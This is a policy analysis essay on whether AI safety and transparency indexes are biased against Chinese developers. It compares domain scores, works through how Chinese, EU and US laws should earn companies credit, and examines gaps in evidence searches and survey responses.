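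Either bias in the index or a real difference in safety could produce this pattern. A critic who suspects bias would expect Chinese companies to do about as well as American ones when graders look at how models behave, and to fall behind when graders look for company documents. But the benchmarks mostly test how a released model responds to harmful requests, and a company can train its model to refuse those without ever testing whether the model could help build a weapon or escape control. Such a company would do well in current harms and deserve an F in risk assessment. The widest gap is in risk assessment, where the criteria concern tests companies have carried out rather than promises they have made.

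The near-tie in current harms may also overstate how well the Chinese companies did. The indicator counts publicly reported incidents, and reviewers marked American companies down for cases that reached courts and newspapers. These included sexual images of minors generated with xAI's Grok, a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and lawsuits blaming OpenAI's and Google's products for deaths. If Chinese media report fewer such cases, or the institute's staff are less likely to find them, the method favours Chinese companies here, even though the institute is Western.

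### Comparing companies with equal totals

Unlike a comparison of averages, the test for item bias holds the overall score constant. The December 2025 edition includes five companies with similar overall scores: xAI (1.17), Z.ai (1.12), Meta (1.10), DeepSeek (1.02) and Alibaba Cloud (0.98). If every domain worked equally well for both countries, the two American and three Chinese companies should have had similar grades in each domain.

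| Domain, December 2025 | Meta and xAI | Three Chinese companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 1.30 | 0.23 | 1.07 |
| Existential safety | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Risk assessment | 1.00 | 1.10 | -0.10 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.00 | 1.10 | -0.10 |
| Information sharing | 1.35 | 1.57 | -0.22 |
| Current harms | 0.65 | 1.20 | -0.55 |

Safety frameworks is the only domain that stands out as harder for the Chinese companies, and the difference would be at least 0.5 however the letter grades were rounded. Governance, which includes three indicators on whistleblowing, does not stand out. Its large gap in the summer edition comes mostly from the three leading American companies, and xAI received the same F as Z.ai and DeepSeek. If the whistleblowing indicators were especially unfair to Chinese companies, they should have lowered those companies' grades more than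 the grade of an American company with a similar total.

This is an illustration, not a proper test, since it compares two companies with three instead of 1,000 people with 1,000. When totals are equal, a low grade in one domain must also be offset by a high one elsewhere, so the Chinese companies' deficit in safety frameworks and surplus in current harms are not fully independent findings. A more serious weakness is that the total comes from the index being tested. If every indicator were biased against Chinese companies to the same degree, their totals would be too low by the same amount, the matching would pair them with weaker American companies, and no single domain would stand out. To detect this kind of bias, an analyst would have to match companies on an outside measure of safety, such as independent tests of their models.

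A domain that stands out isn't necessarily graded unfairly. Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by December 2025 and the Chinese companies had not, so the grades were biased only if the Chinese companies had another way of deciding what to do about a dangerous model. An evaluator can use the numbers to choose which domain to investigate, but can't establish bias without investigating it.

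### Companies that strain the simple story

Mistral is the strongest evidence against the claim that the index favours the West. It is European, it signed both the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice, and it came last. A critic could reply that the index favours self-governance, and that Mistral, like the Chinese companies, has no published framework and works under a government that regulates AI by law. That explains Mistral's F in safety frameworks, but not its F in current harms, where it and DeepSeek did much worse than the other companies on the benchmarks.

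xAI is a problem for the opposite theory, that a company can earn a good grade by producing the right documents. It had a published framework, it had signed the Seoul commitments, and it still failed. Reviewers gave the framework a D because no procedure connects its danger thresholds to decisions about release. They gave xAI an F in current harms, a lower grade than any Chinese company received there.

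Safety frameworks are evidently more than a Western custom. Two companies outside the index have published them. Naver, the South Korean internet company, published its AI Safety Framework in 2024, and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. Both had signed the Seoul commitments, which required such a document, and South Korea co-hosted the summit, so their example suggests that joining an agreement matters more than culture does. It is weaker evidence about companies in China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign and Zhipu had not kept its promise by June 2026.

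### Points for joining international schemes

If joining matters so much, the indicators that reward it deserve a separate check. Companies earn credit on three of the ten information-sharing indicators by taking part in schemes that the G7, the European Union and the Seoul summit set up. A fourth depends on whether anyone at the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

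| Scheme | Five American-owned companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 reporting | Three filed reports | None | No report |
| EU code of practice | Three signed, xAI signed one chapter, Meta declined | None | Signed |
| Seoul commitments | All five signed | Z.ai signed | Signed |
| Superintelligence statement | Staff at three companies signed, but no leaders | Z.ai's chief executive signed | None |

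The EU code is the clearest case of item bias. Signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with European law, so companies with a large European business have a commercial reason to sign that is unrelated to safety. An equally careful company that sells little in Europe lacks that reason. Signing is also a poor guide to openness. In the transparency index, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that has not signed, scored 66, while Mistral, which has signed, scored 18.

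Where a Chinese company has no report under the G7 scheme, the institute notes that the company is not based in a G7 country. Being based elsewhere is a reason to expect fewer Chinese reports, but the institute describes the scheme as being for organisations that develop advanced AI and mentions no condition of nationality. Even if the rules allow a Chinese company to take part, it would face a political obstacle, because it would be reporting to a group that excludes its government. The Seoul indicator is easier to defend because Zhipu's signature shows that a Chinese company could join, though it doesn't show that every Chinese company was invited.

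The three indicators have a small effect on the overall grade. The calculation here assumes that reviewers weigh all ten indicators equally and give an A for joining a scheme, an F for staying out and half credit for xAI's partial signature. The average American company then earns credit for 2.3 of the three schemes and the average Chinese company for 0.33. That difference of about two indicators out of ten is worth 0.79 points in the domain, or 0.13 points overall when averaged across six domains. This is about an eighth of the 1.04-point gap. Removing the three indicators would make the index fairer without changing the ranking much.

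The true effect could be somewhat larger, because membership also counts in the safety frameworks domain. The institute says that companies without a framework gained some credit there for signing commitments, although one reviewer dismissed those as generic. By contrast, the superintelligence statement indicator favours a Chinese company, Z.ai, because it is the only one of the nine whose leader signed the statement.

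### The transparency index

The transparency index allows a finer analysis because its authors publish a yes-or-no score for every indicator. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored nine American companies and four others:

- American: IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, Midjourney 14, xAI 14
- Others: AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18

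The scores used here reproduce the paper's published average of 40.69, although one passage of the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta. The American companies average 43.0 and the others 35.5, a gap of 7.5 points that is much less striking than the one in the safety index. Of the 715 ways to choose four companies from the 13, 234 (about a third) give an average of 35.5 or less. Without IBM, the American average falls to 36.5 and the gap shrinks to one point.

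The gap also depends on who helped prepare the evidence. Six of the seven companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers were American.

| | American companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote their own report | 52.2 (six companies) | 66 (AI21 Labs only) |
| Did not | 24.7 (three companies) | 25.3 (three companies) |
| All | 43.0 | 35.5 |

The foreign companies do slightly better in both rows but worse overall, because more of them are in the low-scoring row. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It suggests that taking part explains the regional gap better than nationality does, but one foreign company in the top row is too few to establish this.

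The effect of taking part is only partly method bias, since a secretive company is also less likely to fill in a report about itself. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or a change log, so outsiders can find the evidence without the company's help. Companies that had written reports still did better on these, averaging 4.6 out of six against 3.5 for the rest. The companies that did not write reports therefore seem somewhat less open, but the difference is much smaller than in the full index, where their average is less than half that of the companies that did.

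Stanford CRFM traced the regional difference to the downstream domain, which covers the period after release. In the detailed scores, the Chinese companies' disclosure is uneven. Alibaba and DeepSeek each satisfied 75% of the indicators on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, while the American companies averaged 31%. Neither Chinese company satisfied any of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, where the American companies averaged 49%.

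Matching companies by total score gives the same result. DeepSeek scored 32 points, close to Meta's 31 and OpenAI's 35. On monitoring after release, DeepSeek scored 0%, Meta 29% and OpenAI 71%. The order reverses for disclosures about the computing power used in training, where DeepSeek scored 44%, Meta 22% and OpenAI 0%. Companies with similar totals can therefore be open in quite different ways, and an index with more questions about training and fewer about monitoring would have put DeepSeek well ahead of OpenAI.

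Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their concepts may follow an American or Western model, since the whole team works in the United States. They suggest that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in other ways that the index would miss. This concern is reasonable for one of the seven monitoring indicators. The other six cover things like rewards for finding flaws, legal protection for outside testers and the reporting of misuse, which a company in any country could publish. xAI and Midjourney also scored zero on all seven, so Chinese companies are not the only ones with that score.

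Alibaba and DeepSeek received the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators, and no other pair of companies matched on more. Two companies with nearly identical scores provide little more evidence than one, so the statistics are weaker than they look. The similarity could come from Chinese law, from releasing open weights or from both companies having disclosed little. Low disclosure is probably important, since Alibaba also matched xAI on 84 indicators.

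### What happened when a lawyer rechecked a famous index

Statistics can point to a suspicious indicator but can't show whether the scorer read the evidence correctly. Economists learned this from an index of shareholder protection that Rafael La Porta and three colleagues published in 1998. It gave each of 49 countries up to six points, one for each of six legal rights, such as the right of small shareholders to challenge a company's decisions. Common-law countries, including the United States and Britain, scored higher than the civil-law countries of continental Europe and elsewhere. More than 100 published papers later used the scores.

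Spamann (2008), in *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, collected the law again for 46 of the countries. He had leading local lawyers answer a questionnaire, checked their answers against statutes and legal commentaries, and wrote a 15-page protocol for turning the law into scores. The original scores had relied mainly on secondary sources such as business guides. Spamann corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries, and his scores correlated at only 0.53 with the old ones. The United States fell from five points, the highest score in the sample, to two, the lowest, and the common-law countries lost their lead.

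Many of the errors came from reading a vague definition generously for one country and strictly for another. Cumulative voting, for example, helps minority shareholders elect a director. Neither Finland nor the United States made it the default, but both let companies adopt it. The original index gave the United States a point and Finland none. Either score would have been defensible if both countries had received it. Spamann also tried defining the rights loosely enough for the United States to keep its five points, and when he applied that reading to every country, the two groups of countries scored almost the same, 4.38 and 4.37.

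Spamann corrected the scores of 25 of the 30 civil-law countries but only eight of the 16 common-law ones. Inconsistent scoring can therefore produce a regional gap even when the criteria are sound. The uneven errors don't prove that the authors favoured legal systems like their own, and the American score was itself one of the worst mistakes.

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2008) did not concede the main point. In *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing*, they revised their original index and built a new one for 72 countries with the help of law firms. According to Spamann, they accepted most of his corrections, but common-law countries still led on both measures. He attributes the lead in the revised index to changed definitions, some of which he considers too vague for anyone to replicate. Better evidence settled most of the disputes about individual countries, and the argument moved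 to what the index should measure.

AI indexes could be inconsistent in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta and Google DeepMind had not published whistleblowing policies, but had either shared details in its survey or published something related, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Repeating Spamann's exercise would mean checking whether the institute's staff looked for equally loose substitutes at Z.ai and DeepSeek, and whether reviewers gave those substitutes the same credit. An outsider could check what the staff looked for, because the institute publishes its evidence. Checking the credit is impossible at present, because reviewers grade whole domains and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

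The transparency index is easier to recheck. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. This high agreement makes careless scoring less likely, but the researchers could still have shared the same assumptions, just as two economists who both took American law for granted could have agreed on Finland's zero.

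## Giving credit for what the law requires

A company has little reason to promise what the law already forces it to do. If a country requires labels on synthetic images, a company there adds them, and a grader who looks for a published labelling policy may not find one. Scoring company documents more carefully would not help, because the evidence is in the law and the product.

A grader can also make the opposite mistake and give a company credit for every safety law its country has passed. A law is weak evidence of what a particular company does, because the law may cover a different danger, the authorities may not enforce it, or the company may break it.

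To avoid missing legal protections, the Future of Life Institute has given reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules along with the evidence on each company since its December 2025 edition. The summary divides the rules into five tiers and lists the relevant ones for each domain. In 2026 the institute added parts of three American state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) to the passages it already quoted from the European code of practice. This material is only background reading, and the institute has no formula for turning a law into points, so each reviewer decides how much credit to give for it.

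### The five tiers of Chinese rules

The tiers differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them. The table follows the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 summary.

| Tier | Example | Why companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| National binding rules | 2023 measures on generative AI services | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension, removal from app stores, lawsuits, sometimes prison |
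| Local binding rules | Shenzhen's AI regulation of 2022 | Mostly fear of losing subsidies, tax breaks or vouchers for computing power |
| Voluntary standards | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | No penalty of their own, but regulators use them to judge compliance with binding rules |
| Drafts | A Shanghai draft standard on testing large models | No penalty, but companies can prepare early and try to influence the final text |
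| Policy guidance | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | No legal penalty, but an effect on subsidies, government contracts and political standing |

The lower tiers matter more than their legal status suggests. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China did not rush to make further binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and it kept its influence through the standards committee TC260. In July 2026, for example, TC260 released a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five levels of risk. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) explains that the level would depend on how likely a risk is and how severe its effects would be. The draft creates no duty yet, but a company that expects its applications to be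 placed in a high level can start preparing.

Leaders' speeches belong to the policy guidance tier. At a conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping named "loss of control" as a risk of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's forum knew of no earlier speech in which Xi had applied the phrase to AI specifically. The contributor was also unsure whether China's leaders share the concerns of foreign safety researchers. A company could not tell from such a speech which tests to run.

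The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or Chinese drafts and standards that are not yet in force. Recent history gives no reason to prefer the promises, since four American developers have weakened their pledges to pause. Drafts are no more reliable. China's draft rules on AI companions required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version only requires the company to intervene in some way and contact a guardian or emergency contact, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A grader should treat both pledges and drafts as statements of intention, and give little credit for them until the company acts on them.

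The legal summary may have raised the Chinese companies' scores at first. Between the July and December 2025 editions, DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and Z.ai from 0.62 to 1.12, an average gain of 0.58 points, while the five American-owned companies gained about 0.1. The December reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, including labelling and incident reporting. The Future of Life Institute concluded that domestic rules gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies on some indicators.

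By the summer of 2026, however, DeepSeek had fallen back to 0.47 and Z.ai to 0.88, even though the reviewers still had the summary. Both the companies' own evidence and the panel had changed by then, so nobody can say how much the summary affected the scores. The summary also doesn't settle how much credit a law should earn a company.

### How the filing procedure works

The strongest Chinese requirement is filing, in which a company assesses a generative AI service and registers it with the authorities before releasing it to the public. The duty comes from the 2023 national measures. It applies to services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every general chatbot. The procedure has four steps:

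1. The company checks its training data, model and safeguards against GB/T 45654-2025, either by itself or with a hired assessor.
2. It sends an assessment report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with material such as its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials review the documents, question the model themselves and pass the case to the national office.
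4. If the national office approves, it adds the service to a public list, and the company may launch.

The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so a company could legally ignore it. The Future of Life Institute explains that companies follow it in practice because it supplies the method for the assessment that the 2023 measures require. If a company fell short, regulators would penalise it for breaking the measures, not the standard. The procedure is also heavily used. According to China Briefing, the authorities had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025, and they added 48 services in March 2026 alone.

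Chinese regulators therefore have the power to stop a release, which California's SB 53 does not give anyone. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that China is ready for one of its companies to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. But a review before release can catch only the risks that inspectors check for.

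The standard's list starts with political offences and also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services where accuracy matters. None of these headings deals with how a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, though some questions about terrorism might touch on it.

The 2024 version of the standard required assessors to put at least 1,000 questions from the company's test bank to the model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable for it to pass. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

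These pass marks are better suited to tests for insults than to tests for weapons recipes. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and a user makes the same dangerous request ten times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. The 90% mark also applies to the whole sample, so a model could fail every question on a subject that few questions cover and still pass.

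Refusal tests measure whether a model declines to help with dangerous tasks, not whether it could help if someone removed its training to refuse. To measure that ability, Anthropic and Meta test versions of their models that lack this training. The difference between refusal and ability is greatest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals.

### Four questions to ask before giving credit

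An evaluator can decide what a law is worth by asking four questions about each indicator:

1. Does the rule require the practice, or only recommend it?
2. Does it cover the risk in question, for the people who would suffer the harm?
3. Do the authorities enforce it?
4. Can outsiders tell whether this particular company complied?

A company gets no credit for a rule that only recommends the practice or that covers some other risk. When a rule does require the practice for the relevant risk, enforcement shows how likely a typical company is to comply. If inspectors find that nine in ten companies follow the rule, a grader who knows nothing else about a company could reasonably give it about 90% of the credit. If nobody inspects, the compliance rate is unknown, and the credit should be small.

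Direct evidence about a company's conduct outweighs evidence about how strictly the law is enforced. However strict enforcement is, a company should get full credit if it visibly does what the law requires and none if it visibly breaks the law. This credit covers only what the law ensures. If the law requires a test but accepts a poor one, a company has to show that its own test was better to earn more credit.

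Companies under the same law should therefore get the same legal credit unless there is evidence that one complied better. The 2026 grades for safety frameworks seem to break this rule, since Chinese regulation cannot explain why DeepSeek scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute gives a better reason elsewhere, saying that reviewers slightly raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because both have dedicated safety teams.

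### Labels and tests for dangerous abilities

Content labelling is the best case for giving companies credit for what Chinese law requires. A binding national measure, in force since September 2025, requires services to put a visible label on synthetic content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, with labelling among the main causes, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that the regulator's Shanghai branch had already run special campaigns to make generative AI companies comply. Outsiders can check compliance by generating images in a company's app and looking for the labels.

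A grader should therefore give Chinese companies most of the credit for watermarking, even if they have published no policy on it. They should not get full credit, because the protection has gaps. A user who agrees to take responsibility for labelling can ask for content without the visible label. Metadata is lost in a screenshot, though a watermark in the image itself may survive. The measure also governs only services in China, so it does little for a reader in Brazil who sees a fake image made with downloaded weights.

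Even full credit for watermarking would hardly change a company's overall grade. Watermarking is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weight the indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on watermarking adds about 0.07 points (4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 6) to that score.

Incident reporting, which the December 2025 reviewers also praised, deserves less credit. Chinese regulators have clarified the duty to report incidents that affect infrastructure inside the country, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. Such a duty could cover a data breach at an AI company, but it might not cover a case where a model gave a user useful advice about a pathogen. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, doesn't close this gap. It mentions AI but creates no new binding duties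 for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Testing for dangerous abilities is the opposite case. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed the risks of the most advanced models or said how companies should assess them. It found no finished voluntary standard on the subject either. The nearest rules belonged to other tiers:

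- Shenzhen's regulation requires an assessment before the use of high-risk AI, but it doesn't specify the risks, and it does not apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang.
- The Shanghai draft lists help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models. A later article narrows the required evaluation to cyberattacks, so even a final version might leave weapons untested.
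- TC260's Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety tests and names weapons knowledge as a risk, but it is guidance.

Under the four questions, Chinese law earned the companies no credit here. They needed to show their own tests, and the institute found none in the documents for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find flaws in real software. The institute did not count this as risk assessment because Z.ai presented the score as an achievement rather than as a danger to assess.

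Chinese institutions have paid more attention to extreme risks since June, but mostly in the lower tiers. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities started work on a safety benchmark for large models in July. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). A September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks. TC260 published Framework 3.0 the same month. The Carnegie Endowment described the previous version as a possible preview of standards and perhaps regulations, and the same is probably true of this one.

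Two other developments have more legal force. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). A company that skipped an obvious test might therefore lose a lawsuit, which is a reason to test. But a court acts only after someone has suffered harm, and the opinion does not require testing before release.

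The other is a set of ethics rules that ten government bodies and other institutions issued in April 2026. They require companies to set up committees that review AI projects before work begins, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. According to Concordia AI, an earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and the final text dropped that phrase. Whether these committees one day require tests for dangerous abilities will depend on supporting standards that two state-affiliated institutes plan to write, so for now the rules earn a little credit for governance and none for risk assessment.

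None of these measures requires a developer to check before release whether its model can help with a weapon, so the institute's finding from June still appears to hold. A general AI law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Three groups of Chinese scholars have drafted one, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing it, saying that it would be too rigid or that conditions were not ripe. China can make binding rules quickly when its regulators want them. The rules on AI companions were finalised about four months after the draft and took effect three months later.

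### The same test for Europe and the United States

Western companies should likewise get credit only for what their laws ensure. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice plays much the same role as GB/T 45654-2025 in China, but is far stricter about dangerous abilities. Companies that sign it promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, with open-ended testing and reproducible results.

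Fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. But under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing the duties only in August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. A grader in June could count the law as a reason to expect compliance later, but not as proof of compliance.

Graders should not give this credit automatically. Mistral, for example, signed the code, but the institute found no safety framework and no mention of tests for dangerous abilities in the documents for Mistral Large 3. Companies that sign the code send their main safety documents to the EU's AI Office and often don't have to publish them, so Mistral may have done work that outsiders cannot see. The same is true of a Chinese company that has filed its assessment report with the Cyberspace Administration, so a grader who gives one of them the benefit of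 the doubt should give it to the other.

The Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer sufficiently powerful models in Europe. Legal credit should therefore depend on which markets a company serves, not on where it is based.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The New York and Illinois laws contain similar provisions. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a summary. But the law refers to the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for, so a company with an undemanding framework can comply by running undemanding tests. SB 53 should earn credit for securing openness and some consistency between a company's rules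 and its conduct, but it doesn't secure good testing. Illinois also requires independent audits, which could secure more if the state enforces them.

Enforcement in California has hardly begun. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

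| Law | Requires the practice? | Covers catastrophic risk? | Enforced? | Can outsiders tell? | Credit it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labelling measure | Yes | No, it covers deception | Yes | Yes, by using the product | Most of the credit for watermarking |
| Chinese filing procedure | Yes, for content tests | Very little | Yes, before launch | Only that the company filed | Some credit for current harms |
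| Chinese guidance on dangerous abilities | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | Yes | Only since August 2026 | Only in part | Partial credit for testing, more with evidence |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for publication | Yes | Hardly yet | Yes | Credit for openness, not for quality |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which makes grades for these frameworks harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The frameworks began as self-governance but are now at least partly a way to comply with the law. Yet the institute discounted only the Chinese companies' ratings for reflecting regulation "rather than independent safety leadership".

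If the index is meant to measure leadership, it should also discount the frameworks that American law requires. If it is meant to measure protection, which is the better choice for a safety grade, it should give companies in both countries full credit for what the law requires, because a safety measure protects people equally whether a company adopts it voluntarily or to avoid a fine. A legal duty may even deserve more confidence than a pledge, since a company can't cancel it when a competitor pulls ahead.

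### The charge of passivity

The institute urged the three Chinese companies to do proactive safety research. Its harshest criticism was that leaving existential safety to the government is "complete passivity". Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of observations from China's main AI conference, gives that criticism some support. It describes Chinese developers as treating safety largely as compliance, under regulators who focus on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

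The best reply is that obeying a strict regulator is a respectable way to be safe. Few passengers would prefer an airline that wrote its own rules for inspecting engines. The institute's reviewers accept much of this argument, since they concluded that the credibility of AI safety can no longer rest on self-governance and requires outside verification. Some Western companies agree. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a sign of progress.

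The reply works only where the government has made a suitable rule. On content labels, a Chinese company can defer to the law and still protect people. On weapons and loss of control, it has no binding rule to defer to, and following non-binding guidance still requires the company to choose the tests, run them and decide what to do about the results. A developer is also likely to notice a new danger in its model before any official does, so even under an excellent law, somebody at the company has to look for problems the law doesn't mention. The core of the criticism is therefore fair on existential safety.

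The word "complete" is not justified. The same 2026 edition credits Z.ai with some proactive safety research in its products and with measures against threats from models it uses internally. Later in the year, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Concordia AI noted in October that the Chinese model Kimi had curbed its help with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek published its risk policy in December.

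A fairer indicator would score every company on what it does about serious dangers that no binding rule covers. American companies would lose points on it too. The institute found that none of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. The European code mentions such trials only as one possible method, so a company that waits for the law to require one is deferring to government too.

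## Finding evidence that is unpublished or in another language

A company that does more than its country's law requires gets no credit if the graders never see the evidence. They may have searched in the wrong language, the company may have ignored their questions, or only a regulator may have a copy. The score then falls for a reason unrelated to safety. But the same low score is correct if the evidence doesn't exist, so graders have to work out why they didn't find any.

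### Searching in English

For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched Google in English, and they accept that this may have turned up too little about foreign companies. To reduce this risk, a Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek and annotated the Chinese documents for each indicator.

The Future of Life Institute does not say which languages its staff searched in for the safety index. Its summary of Chinese law includes some legal terms in Chinese, but that doesn't show whether anyone looked for company documents in Chinese. The institute says it applied "consistent search protocols" to every company. A consistent protocol can itself create bias, because the same English search will find less about a company that publishes mainly in Chinese.

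A better model is Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit project that has scored internet and telecommunications companies on privacy and free expression since 2015. According to its *Methods & Standards*, its international researchers read each company's policies in the language of the market where the company operates.

Searchers also need to know where to look. Blankvoort (2025), in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI*, describes this difficulty for a European index of open-source models. Chinese developers put most major releases on Hugging Face, the platform that Western developers use, but outsiders often miss lesser-known models on two Chinese-only platforms, ModelScope and WiseModel. Much Chinese research also appears in English, so a search in English probably misses fewer research papers than company policies and notices.

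Even a careful search in a familiar language misses a lot. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for the six companies that had not written their own reports. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed, and for eight, the team found material that the agent had missed. For Alibaba, both figures were 16. The team added the agent's useful finds before scoring, so these gaps did not lower the final scores.

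Four of the six companies were American or French, so language cannot explain all the misses. But when two searchers each find much that the other missed, both have probably missed other evidence too. Alibaba had the most mismatches, and 14 of the agent's 16 extra finds for it were about the period after release, which accounts for most of the gap between American and foreign companies.

### Companies that do not answer

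Evaluators can fill some of these gaps by asking the companies. The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. All five American-owned companies except xAI answered, but Z.ai was the only one of the other four to do so.

The five companies that answered averaged 1.83 points, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. The lowest scorer among those that answered (Z.ai, 0.88) finished just above the highest scorer among the rest (Alibaba Cloud, 0.87). If answering had nothing to do with scores, the five that answered would all outscore the other four once in 126 times.

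Answering may not have caused the higher scores, since a company that tests its models thoroughly has more to report and may be readier to reply. Answering directly adds little to the score because it is only one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weigh them equally, an A instead of an F on that indicator adds about 0.07 points to the overall score (4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That is far smaller than the gap of 1.25 points, though it could explain why Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

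A reply to the survey can also help indirectly, by giving reviewers evidence that the company has not published. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, which dominates the governance domain. But replying helps only if the company has something to report. Z.ai returned the survey and still received an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud did not return it and received a D-.

The transparency index depends more on companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) and six whose reports the research team compiled.

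| Who wrote the report | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 7 | 54 |
| The research team | 6 | 25 |
| The research team, for Alibaba and DeepSeek | 2 | 29 |
| The research team, for Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 4 | 23 |

The two Chinese companies scored slightly higher than the other companies with compiled reports. This makes a large penalty from the language barrier less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a fuller search might still have raised their scores.

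When companies write their own reports, they disclose new information that no earlier search in any language could have found, so the 29-point gap between the two ways of reporting also doesn't measure what the searchers missed. In the index's first edition, in 2023, the team compiled every report and the average score was 37. In 2024 the companies wrote their own reports on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. According to Wan and colleagues, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which would account for most of the 21-point rise, even though the list of companies had changed.

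Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37. Meta and IBM wrote their own reports in both years, and Meta lost 29 points while IBM gained 31. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators by 2025, and Mistral had switched to a flagship model with closed weights, so these changes are weak evidence of the effect of a compiled report alone.

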